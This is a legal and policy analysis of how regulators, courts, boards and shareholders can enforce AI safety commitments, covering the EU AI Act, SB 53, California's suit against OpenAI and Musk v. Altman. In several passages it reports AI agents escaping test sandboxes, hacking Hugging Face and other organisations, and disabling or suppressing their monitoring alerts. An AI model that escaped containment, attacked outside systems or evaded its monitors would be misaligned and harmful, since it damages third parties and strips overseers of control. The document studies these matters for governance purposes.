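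Failing to answer a request carries the same maximum fine as breaking the act's other rules, so a company can't lower its maximum fine by concealing a breach. It might still treat the fine as a cost of business. If releasing a model on time is worth €1 billion to the company and it expects a 50% chance of a €1.2 billion fine, the expected fine is €600 million and the release is still profitable. Restricting sales is a stronger threat because it takes away the gain.

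A separate regulation, in force since August 10, governs how the Commission carries out evaluations and imposes fines. It includes rules for choosing independent experts and giving them technical access, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS reports that, under the draft, this access could extend to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts it. Companies may see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings. These rights protect them from mistaken accusations, but exercising them takes time. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that the draft provided for interim measures in urgent cases.

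The Commission first used its new powers to request information. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily supplied documents about incidents in which their agents hacked other organisations. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

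Virkkunen said the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten companies, including some in China, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. OpenAI and Anthropic each received two requests, and the Commission had their replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments.

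Those replies came four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The Commission had still not opened formal proceedings by December 6, when a spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the answers (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with its plans expected proceedings in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg also warned that formal investigations could worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. So even a regulator that no company can dismiss may face political consequences when it acts.

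### Does the AI Act cover internal testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's incidents both began in tests. In Anthropic's incidents, a testing partner's mistake gave Claude real internet access, and Claude broke into the systems of three organisations, partly by exploiting weak passwords.

The central legal dispute is whether the exemption protects the companies. In Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks it "a bit of a stretch" to argue that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. Bot Mutiny reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not enforce the act during testing, but can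 do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers.

Bloomberg's sources also argued that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. KultureGeek connects this to Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks from developing them. On this argument, the provider would have breached Article 55 by assessing risk poorly, and the escape would only be evidence of that.

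Scannell's objection is strong for a model that never goes on sale, because the exemption depends on whether the model has reached the market and contains no exception for escapes. The exemption does exclude "testing in real-world conditions", but that phrase describes planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test isolated. The objection is weaker for a model already on sale. CBS News reports that OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased. If the other was on the European market by July, the Commission could argue that OpenAI's duties already applied to it.

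The official's position would limit the Commission's power even if a court accepted it. The Commission could challenge a company's decision to run a dangerous test without monitoring only after the test had gone wrong. Fear of a fine might make companies more careful beforehand, but the Article 55 argument would do more for prevention because it would let the Commission examine a company's precautions before an escape.

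### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, whose whistleblower rules cover some employees of frontier developers, also imposes duties on the companies. The main ones apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar.

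| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

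Under SB 53, these developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state's attorney general enforces the act. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and the attorney general can sue them. Neither state's law gives officials a general power to test a model or block its release.

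SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents is narrower than it sounds. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody appears to have been hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that the act didn't require it to report the attack. The 15-day reporting deadline also runs from when the developer discovers an incident, which is little help when staff see the warning signs but don't understand them.

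Federal law could displace both acts. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for proposals for federal legislation that would override them. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. Companies may still be less willing to invest in complying with rules that might be overridden.

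### Writing a weaker framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow a safety framework that the developer writes itself. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI has taken advantage of this. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU AI Act's code of practice. Its older Preparedness Framework remained in effect, but OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 only for failing to comply with the newer one. Not For Private Gain compares the two clause by clause and calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one.

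| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reach a critical capability in biology or chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group, an internal body | Decides which threats matter, whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | No such responsibility |
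| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Largely not covered |

The difference over internal models matters most, because the attack on Hugging Face came from models being tested. A company could comply with a framework that mainly covers public releases and still run dangerous experiments.

Not For Private Gain is a critic of OpenAI's restructuring, and there is an innocent explanation for why the binding framework is weaker than the voluntary document. A company that faces a penalty for every broken promise will naturally promise only what it is sure it can deliver, and keep its more ambitious aims in a voluntary document. SB 53's penalties therefore do not protect those aims.

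SB 53 requires a company's safety framework to address certain subjects, including catastrophic risks from internal use and from models that evade oversight. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the act doesn't set a minimum standard for the safeguards, so a company can lawfully weaken them if it does so openly and still addresses every required subject. A weak framework protects a company less under the EU's AI Act, because Article 55 imposes duties that don't depend on what the company has promised.

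OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is voluntary, but it may still have legal force as a public statement. California's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company did not implement the continuous, robust monitoring that the framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Consumer protection law forbids businesses to mislead the public about what they do, so a company that advertises a strict policy may have to follow it. A company can avoid future liability by advertising less, so strict enforcement of voluntary promises would give companies more reason to make vague ones.

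### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the Superior Court in San Francisco. The suit also names a hundred unidentified defendants, a common practice that lets the state add people later. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but broke its own policies and kept experimenting when it had evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The Attorney General also alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment.

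The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

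The cover of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The state could still use breaches of other statutes as evidence of "unlawful" practices. The older unfair competition and nuisance laws are broad enough to cover conduct that SB 53's narrow definition of an incident may miss, but the state must persuade a court that they apply to AI testing.

Apart from the Hugging Face hack, the complaint alleges access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026 and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level control of some of OpenAI's critical systems. Bonta also cites OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

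OpenAI itself admitted to the attorney general's office that it had more than 80 losses of control during testing. Bonta's office has also called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. That wording suggests 80 attacks on outsiders. OpenAI's admission does not establish this, because losses of control might include both an agent breaking into another company's servers and one ignoring an instruction inside a test.

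The dispute over documents began before the suit, with a subpoena that Attorney General Bonta served on OpenAI on September 30. It covered incidents arising from the company's operations and models generally (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". It says the company sent publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, summarises this as an accusation of obstructing the state's investigations. Lecher, in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports Bonta's complaint that details of dozens of other incidents were missing.

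If the allegation is true, OpenAI withheld the information the state most needed. The state cannot tell from a total of 80 whether the losses of control were becoming more serious, whether the same fault kept recurring, or what managers did after each one. It could use those details to decide which safeguards to demand.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. After the subpoena, he had said the company would provide information about the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's response.

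Both sides may be partly right. OpenAI has published a great deal about the Hugging Face incident, but that does not answer a complaint about the other incidents. But the public has only the state's description of what OpenAI handed over, and the company may have had lawful objections to some of the demands. The reply that other laboratories have the same problem is relevant to whether Bonta chose his target fairly, and he said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. That reply is a weak defence to the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards.

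California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and end the alleged nuisance. It also wants the company to restore money or property it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But the state also alleges misleading statements to customers, and if a court counted a million of those as separate violations, the maximum would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

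The order to change practices could matter more than the money, because it could bind management's decisions about future tests. The suit also gives the state another way to get documents. Each side in a civil case can demand evidence from the other, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses without good reason.

### How a company can lawfully narrow access

A company can comply with every demand and still limit what an agency learns, most simply by reading the demands narrowly. If an official asks for "security incidents", the company may leave out a case in which an AI agent evaded its monitor but never reached an outside system. The official can ask for "loss-of-control events" instead, but has to know that the company keeps records under that name. If the official demands everything, the company can object that the demand is too broad, and even a successful demand may produce more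 documents than the agency can read.

A company can benefit as much from delaying its answers as from withholding them. It can ask for an extension, negotiate over search terms and deliver the easy documents first. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint describes a pause in the training of OpenAI's most capable models that the company announced on September 25 and ended on October 1. Bonta served his subpoena the day before the pause ended. Even a prompt reply would have come too late for him to judge the decision to resume before OpenAI acted on it. Documents that arrive after such a decision can't change it, but they may help to punish the company or guide the next decision.

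Redaction is often justified. A report on a break-in may contain passwords, employees' names or details of an unfixed flaw. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but they must describe the nature of the redactions and keep the full version for five years. An agency that can compel disclosure has less reason to accept the same redactions, since it can keep the material confidential. If the company disagrees, the agency may need a judge to decide.

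Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, so that people can ask their lawyers frank questions. If lawyers run the internal investigation of an accident, privilege can also cover some of the most candid discussion of it. The underlying facts are not privileged. A company may withhold a lawyer's memo about why an alert went unanswered, but the alert is still evidence, and the engineer who received it can still be a witness. An agency therefore does better to ask for logs and interviews than for the company's conclusions.

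A company can mislead testers without saying anything false by choosing which version of a model they receive. The complaint alleges that OpenAI experiments with models that lack the released versions' safeguards. Suppose the released version refuses 99 of 100 requests to attack a computer, and the experimental version refuses 10. A tester who receives only the released version would record 1 attack, while OpenAI's staff would be working with a model that makes 90. The tester's result would be accurate, but it would not show how dangerous an internal test is. Testers need to know which version they have, what safeguards surround it, and whether the company has a more capable one.

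### The staff an agency needs

An agency can overcome most of these obstacles if it has people who know what to ask for. Lawyers can enforce a deadline, but the agency needs an engineer to notice that a weekend is missing from a set of logs. The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. Bonta can bring in experts at the OpenAI Foundation's expense, at least to check that OpenAI keeps the restructuring agreements.

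The amount of evidence is also a problem. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before and during the attack on Hugging Face. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need nearly 1,170 hours, or about 29 working weeks, to read them all. Ten analysts could finish in three weeks, but the attack is only one of more than 80 incidents. An agency could use AI to sort the messages, but it would need staff who could check the results. It should also be wary of relying on a model from the company under investigation.

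Testing a model takes rarer skills. Virkkunen said models had become so advanced that evaluating them was increasingly hard and required great expertise and enough time. The Commission therefore sent companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work along with its questions. Outside evaluators share the work, but the regulator then depends partly on people whom the companies may have chosen. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on the qualifications and independence such evaluators need.

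The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel of independent experts, which can prompt an evaluation by warning about a model. The panel first met in person on November 23, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, nearly four months after the enforcement powers began. Its part-time experts can advise on which risks deserve attention, but other people are still needed to run the tests and read the logs every day.

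Agencies have to recruit these people from a small field where AI companies are the main employers. Former employees of a company know where to look for its records, but may be unable to investigate it because of a conflict of interest, like the one that led Paul Christiano to recuse himself at the American institute. Staff without such ties avoid the conflict, but need time to learn how a frontier developer works before they can recognise an evasive answer.

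## Who can enforce these rights in court

When a company defies its safety committee or withholds documents from an official, whoever holds the right usually needs a judge to make the company comply. The judge must first decide whether the claimant has standing, the legal entitlement to bring that claim. Many people with a strong interest in how an AI company behaves have no standing, and others can sue only over something narrower than the decision that worries them.

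| Claimant | Main claim | Main obstacle | Most useful order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | The PBC broke the contract on the SSC's approval right | Most of its directors also direct the PBC | Stop the release until the committee approves |
| One Foundation director | Breach of charitable trust | Delaware law may apply instead of California's | Correct the breach |
| Anthropic's trustees | The company refused to seat a director they elected | No known claim over a release | Declare who the directors are |
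| Shareholders | The board neglected the public benefit or failed to oversee safety | Strong legal protection for directors | Change the decision or pay damages to the company |
| Attorneys general | Breach of the restructuring agreements or of charity law | Limited staff and evidence | Carry out the promise |
| Donors | Breach of the terms of a gift | The gift must have had terms about safety | Return to those terms |
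| Members of the public | Injury to themselves | No right to enforce a company's mission | Compensation |

### When the overseers sue

If the PBC released a model without an approval that its contract with the OpenAI Foundation required, the Foundation could sue for breach and ask a judge to stop the release. The SSC probably could not sue by itself, because it is part of the Foundation and not a separate legal body. Unless the Foundation's board has authorised the SSC to go to court, the full board would have to vote on whether to sue, and nine of its 11 directors are also directors of the PBC.

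Section 5142 of the California Corporations Code lets a single director of a charity sue, without the board's backing, to stop or correct a breach of charitable trust, meaning a failure to use the charity's assets for their proper purpose. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that directors who lose their seats after suing can continue the case, so their colleagues cannot end it by voting them out. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano have the least reason to hesitate to sue, because they serve only on the Foundation's board. But OpenAI could object that Delaware law governs the Foundation's directors because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. Either man would also have to prove a breach of charitable trust, which is harder than proving that the PBC ignored a refusal.

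Directors of a for-profit Delaware company have less power to sue. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) that holding a board seat does not entitle a director to sue on the company's behalf. But directors can ask a judge to make the company open its records to them if they need the records for their work on the board. This could be very useful to a director appointed by Anthropic's trust, who could find a hidden test result and try to persuade the board to act before the model is released.

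Anthropic's trustees would have a strong claim if the company refused to seat a director they had elected. Any stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist court for company disputes, to decide who the lawful directors are, and the court usually hears such cases quickly. The trustees have no known claim over a model release, though their unpublished agreement could contain one.

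### Whether a contract can bind a board

If the Foundation sued, the PBC might argue that the contract was invalid from the start. Under Delaware law, a company's board directs its business unless the charter provides otherwise, and another organisation's committee takes over part of that role if it can forbid a release.

In February 2024 the Court of Chancery accepted a similar argument against Moelis & Company, an investment bank. The bank had promised its founder and controlling stockholder that it would get his approval before taking many important steps. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that terms like these were void because they gave the founder authority that the law reserves for the board.

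The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling in January 2026. It reasoned that the bank could lawfully have put the same terms in its charter, so the contract was only voidable, meaning it stood unless somebody challenged it in time (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The shareholder had sued nine years after the contract became public, which the court held was too late. The court did not decide whether a prompt challenge would have succeeded.

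LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026) describes *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance*, a later decision of more than 100 pages on the consequences for other companies.

Meanwhile, in 2024, Delaware's legislature added Section 122(18) to the corporation law to let a company make such contracts with its stockholders. The terms must be ones the charter could lawfully contain and must not conflict with other mandatory rules, according to Baker Donelson's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*. The OpenAI Foundation is a stockholder of the PBC, and the restructuring that called for its contract came after the amendment. An argument that the approval right interferes too much with the PBC's board would therefore probably fail. The two sides are more likely to fight over what the contract covers, such as whether the committee must approve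 a training run.

The law is less clear for older contracts. Hoggatt and colleagues report that the change expressly did not apply retroactively, while Baker Donelson says it did, except in lawsuits already under way. This disagreement could matter for Anthropic's agreements with its trust, which dates from 2023. It matters less for the trust's power to elect directors, because that power is in the company's charter.

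Even under a valid contract, damages would be almost useless to the Foundation, because nobody can put a price on the danger of an early release. The Foundation also owns about 26% of the PBC, so it might even gain financially from the breach. Both facts are good reasons for a judge to order the PBC to delay the release instead of awarding damages.

### Shareholders and the public benefit

Stockholders can sue over how the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) balance profit against the public benefit, but the statute strongly protects directors. Under section 365 of Delaware's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter, directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. They satisfy their duties to stockholders if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

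Section 365 also makes it very hard to win damages. Delaware companies may excuse their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones. Under the section, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to strike the balance has not been disloyal, unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

Under Section 367, shareholders can bring such a suit only if they together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

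Anthropic's listing therefore made suits much easier to bring. A shareholder now needs only about 0.00013% of the company, rather than the 2% that would cost $30 billion at its expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI is still unlisted, so claimants would need 2% of its shares, worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation given in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

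Anthropic's trust appears to fall below the threshold. It holds one unlisted share with no claim on profits, which is neither 2% of the company nor worth $2 million on the market. Anthropic created the trust to protect its mission, but the trust probably cannot sue the board for neglecting that mission, while a moderately wealthy investor can. The trust's directors could sue as shareholders if they owned enough stock, but a director receiving $325,000 a year in stock awards would need more than six years to reach $2 million if the share price held steady.

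No Delaware court appears to have held the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) liable for neglecting its purpose. Delaware created the form in 2013. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco) reports that the court first ruled on PBC directors' duties on July 29, 2026. The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. MPower needed capital, and two existing investors agreed to provide it on terms that would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the independent committee of directors that had negotiated the deal.

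These stockholders argued that the committee should have done more to find out whether other investors would offer better terms. The court dismissed the claims because they challenged only the committee's treatment of the stockholders' financial interests, not its overall balancing of interests. It also interpreted "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" to cover only waste, which roughly means giving away the company's assets for nothing. According to Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026), the judge would almost certainly also have dismissed the claim against the committee under a separate protection for directors.

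The decision confirms that a PBC's directors need not seek the best financial result for stockholders, which helps a board that wants to delay a release. It gives the same freedom to a board that releases a model after considering the danger. Stockholders who own enough shares to sue usually care more about their returns than about the PBC's purpose, so the lack of successful suits does not prove that every PBC has respected its purpose.

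OpenAI's charter may allow a different kind of suit. It requires directors to consider only the mission on safety issues, so a stockholder could accuse them of breaching the charter by considering profit. Section 367 restricts only suits over how directors balance competing interests, so its ownership threshold might not apply, and the protection in section 365 might not either. No court has decided this. The stockholder would also need evidence of what the directors had considered, and the minutes are unlikely to show that they approved a release for profit.

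### Liability for failing to oversee safety

Shareholders can also sue directors who did not try to oversee the company. Under the Court of Chancery's 1996 *Caremark* decision and later cases, shareholders must show that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, or that the directors had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings. The law treats either failure as disloyalty, so a company cannot excuse its directors from paying damages. These suits do not depend on the balancing duty in section 365, so the ownership threshold should not apply to them.

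Few such claims succeed, but two cases involving deaths went further than most. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries after contaminated ice cream killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and let the suit continue. In 2021 the Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee on aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

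By this reasoning, the safety of its models is mission critical for a frontier AI company, and a board that received no safety reports would be in serious legal danger. But the duty only requires directors to have a working oversight system. It doesn't require them to make good decisions, so directors who hear from a safety committee every month and then approve a reckless release have probably met it. They also have a defence if managers kept warnings from them, because they can't have consciously ignored warnings they never received.

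Unusually, OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the Foundation, so a shareholder of the PBC could ask what system the PBC's own board had for overseeing safety. The answer may depend partly on whether the PBC has set up the audit and risk committee that OpenAI promised the attorneys general.

Delaware judges are much more willing to find a failure of oversight when a company broke the law than when it took a business risk that went badly. California's SB 53 may therefore help shareholders, because it legally requires developers to follow their published safety frameworks. But these suits usually begin after an accident, and any damages go to the company, not the people it harmed. Shareholders must also have owned their shares when the failure happened, so investors who first bought Anthropic stock at its listing in November 2026 cannot sue over earlier failures.

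The Blue Bell and Boeing shareholders built their cases on internal records, which section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect for a proper purpose. Boeing handed over more than 600,000 pages. In March 2025 the state narrowed this right, mainly to formal documents such as minutes and materials given to directors. Shareholders can now get emails and other informal records only in limited circumstances, for example if the company kept no minutes or if they have strong proof that they need a specific record.

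Formal documents are enough to show that a board never discussed safety. They are much less useful if management misled the board, because a test result that managers left out of the directors' papers will also be missing from the shareholder's copies. Shareholders may still inspect contracts made under section 122(18), so an OpenAI shareholder with a proper purpose could probably see the unpublished contract on the SSC's approval right, though the company could require them to keep it confidential.

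### The restructuring agreements as contracts

California's attorney general does not need shares to sue OpenAI, but the PBC is not a party to the memorandum he signed in October 2025, even though many of its promises concern what the PBC will do. If the PBC broke one of them, the attorney general would have to sue the Foundation for failing to make its subsidiary comply. The Foundation could hardly argue that it lacked the power to do so, since it can replace the PBC's directors, but this route is slower than an order against the PBC itself when it is about to release a model.

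Breaches of specific promises are the easiest to prove. If the state sued over the PBC's apparently overdue mission report, a judge could settle the dispute by checking the date it was due. The memorandum also requires OpenAI's governance guidelines to be "robust", and it would be much harder to prove that they are not.

If OpenAI released a model over the SSC's objection, it would seriously breach its promise that the committee would keep its authority to halt releases. But if the committee approves a dangerous model, OpenAI has not broken that promise. The attorney general would then need another legal basis, such as the consumer protection and nuisance laws that California used in its November 2026 suit.

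The memorandum lists no penalties or other remedies. A judge would therefore apply ordinary contract law and choose mainly between damages and an order to perform. The state would struggle to show that it had lost money because of a missing report or an early release, so an order would be more useful. Disobeying the order would be contempt of court, which a judge can punish with fines.

The attorney general's most drastic option is to challenge the restructuring itself. He agreed not to object to it on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If that proved false, he could argue that his promise no longer bound him. But a court would be very reluctant to undo a transaction that investors have since relied on, so the threat is more credible in a case of major deception than in a dispute over one model.

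His right to hire experts at the Foundation's expense is also of limited use. Under paragraph 20 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, it applies when he reviews transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change in the PBC's mission or control. A disputed release is not one of these transactions, so the memorandum would not require the Foundation to pay for experts to examine the model. A change to the SSC's authority, which requires advance notice under a different paragraph, isn't one either.

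OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent. But the Foundation controls the PBC only while it holds its special Class N shares, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give them up. If the board gave them up for a bad reason, the attorney general could still sue under charity law, which does not depend on the memorandum.

### Donors and *Musk v. Altman*

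Elon Musk sued in federal court in August 2024 to enforce OpenAI's mission, relying on his status as a donor. He had given the nonprofit about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. The case established less than its publicity suggested, but it produced a useful ruling on standing.

In an order issued after a January 2026 hearing, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk had standing as a donor to enforce a charitable trust, rejecting OpenAI's argument that donors could not do so (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Until 1964, only California's attorney general could enforce such a trust. The state's Supreme Court then let others with a special interest in the trust sue, partly because attorneys general could not in practice police every charity. In 2005, a California appeal court let a donor sue over a university chair that the recipient had failed to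 fill as agreed. Gonzalez Rogers applied the same principle to Musk, even though his money had passed through intermediaries.

A donor can enforce only the terms of the gift. A donation can create a trust if it is made for a specific purpose, but not if it is made for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had attached two conditions to his donations, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source. The judge left it to the trial to decide whether he had. Neither condition would let a donor stop the release of a dangerous model, and a duty to publish the technology might make such a release more likely.

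By the time of the verdict, Musk's two main claims against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit). He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. He wanted the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and unwind the restructuring, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

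On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, which made August 2021 the cutoff, and the cutoff for unjust enrichment was August 2022, as International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports. Musk had argued that OpenAI changed so gradually that he could not have discovered the full extent of the change until 2023.

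The jury was only advisory, so the judge had to decide. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's finding, adopted it and dismissed the claims. Law professor Shari Diamond told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that an advisory verdict has "no standing" before a higher court, so an appeal would have to attack the judge's own findings.

Musk immediately said he would appeal, but he first needed a separate final judgment because his competition claims in the same case are still pending. He asked for one on May 19. When Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, reviewed the case some time after August 10, the court had not granted his request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reported only that he had said he would appeal.

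The ruling therefore leaves open whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust and whether OpenAI breached it. Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip those questions if they found the claims late. Nor did they decide on Microsoft's role or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by recruiting its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Schrager reports in *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* that the judge had just begun hearing evidence on remedies when the verdict arrived. So nobody knows whether she would have removed a chief executive or unwound a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

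The judgment also does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring many charitable trust claims, far longer than Musk had. The longer deadline matters because a charity can drift from its purpose in small steps. A donor may not have enough evidence to sue after the first step, and may lose the right to sue by waiting for proof.

Members of the public have the weakest position. A person or company that an AI agent harms can sue for that harm, as Hugging Face could over the attack on its systems. Someone who only fears what a future model might do cannot enforce OpenAI's mission or Anthropic's public benefit purpose. They can ask California's attorney general to act, or to let them sue in the state's name over a charitable trust, but the attorney general may refuse.

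### Court time and release time

Most of these cases moved too slowly to affect the release of a model. Musk's claims took 21 months to reach a verdict in federal court. The *Drakes Landing* stockholders sued in 2025 and lost in July 2026 without a trial. In the Moelis litigation, almost two years passed between the ruling against the contract and its reversal.

Claimants who cannot wait for a trial can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until then. They usually have to show that they are likely to win, that they would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that the order would be fair and in the public interest. Musk sought one in December 2024 to stop OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, and the judge refused it about three months later. She called the existence of a charitable trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails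 To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she also wrote that if a trust existed and was breached, the balance of fairness would "certainly tip towards plaintiffs", as quoted in *What the headlines miss about the latest decision*.

The whole case was unlikely to be ready for trial before 2027 or 2028. Judge Gonzalez Rogers thought the public interest was important enough to offer an earlier trial on the main claim, to be held that autumn. Even that trial did not begin until April 2026.

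The Court of Chancery can move more quickly. When Twitter sued Musk in July 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company, the court scheduled a trial for October. Three months is fast for a court, but an AI company can make release and training decisions in less time. In September 2026, OpenAI released one version of Astra and was already deciding whether to release the next. It also paused training that month for six days.

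If a release is two weeks away, only a temporary restraining order would reliably arrive in time, because a judge can issue one within days or even hours. In California, a claimant can usually get an emergency hearing with about one day's notice. If the judge grants the order, a fuller hearing normally follows within 15 days, or 22 if there is good reason.

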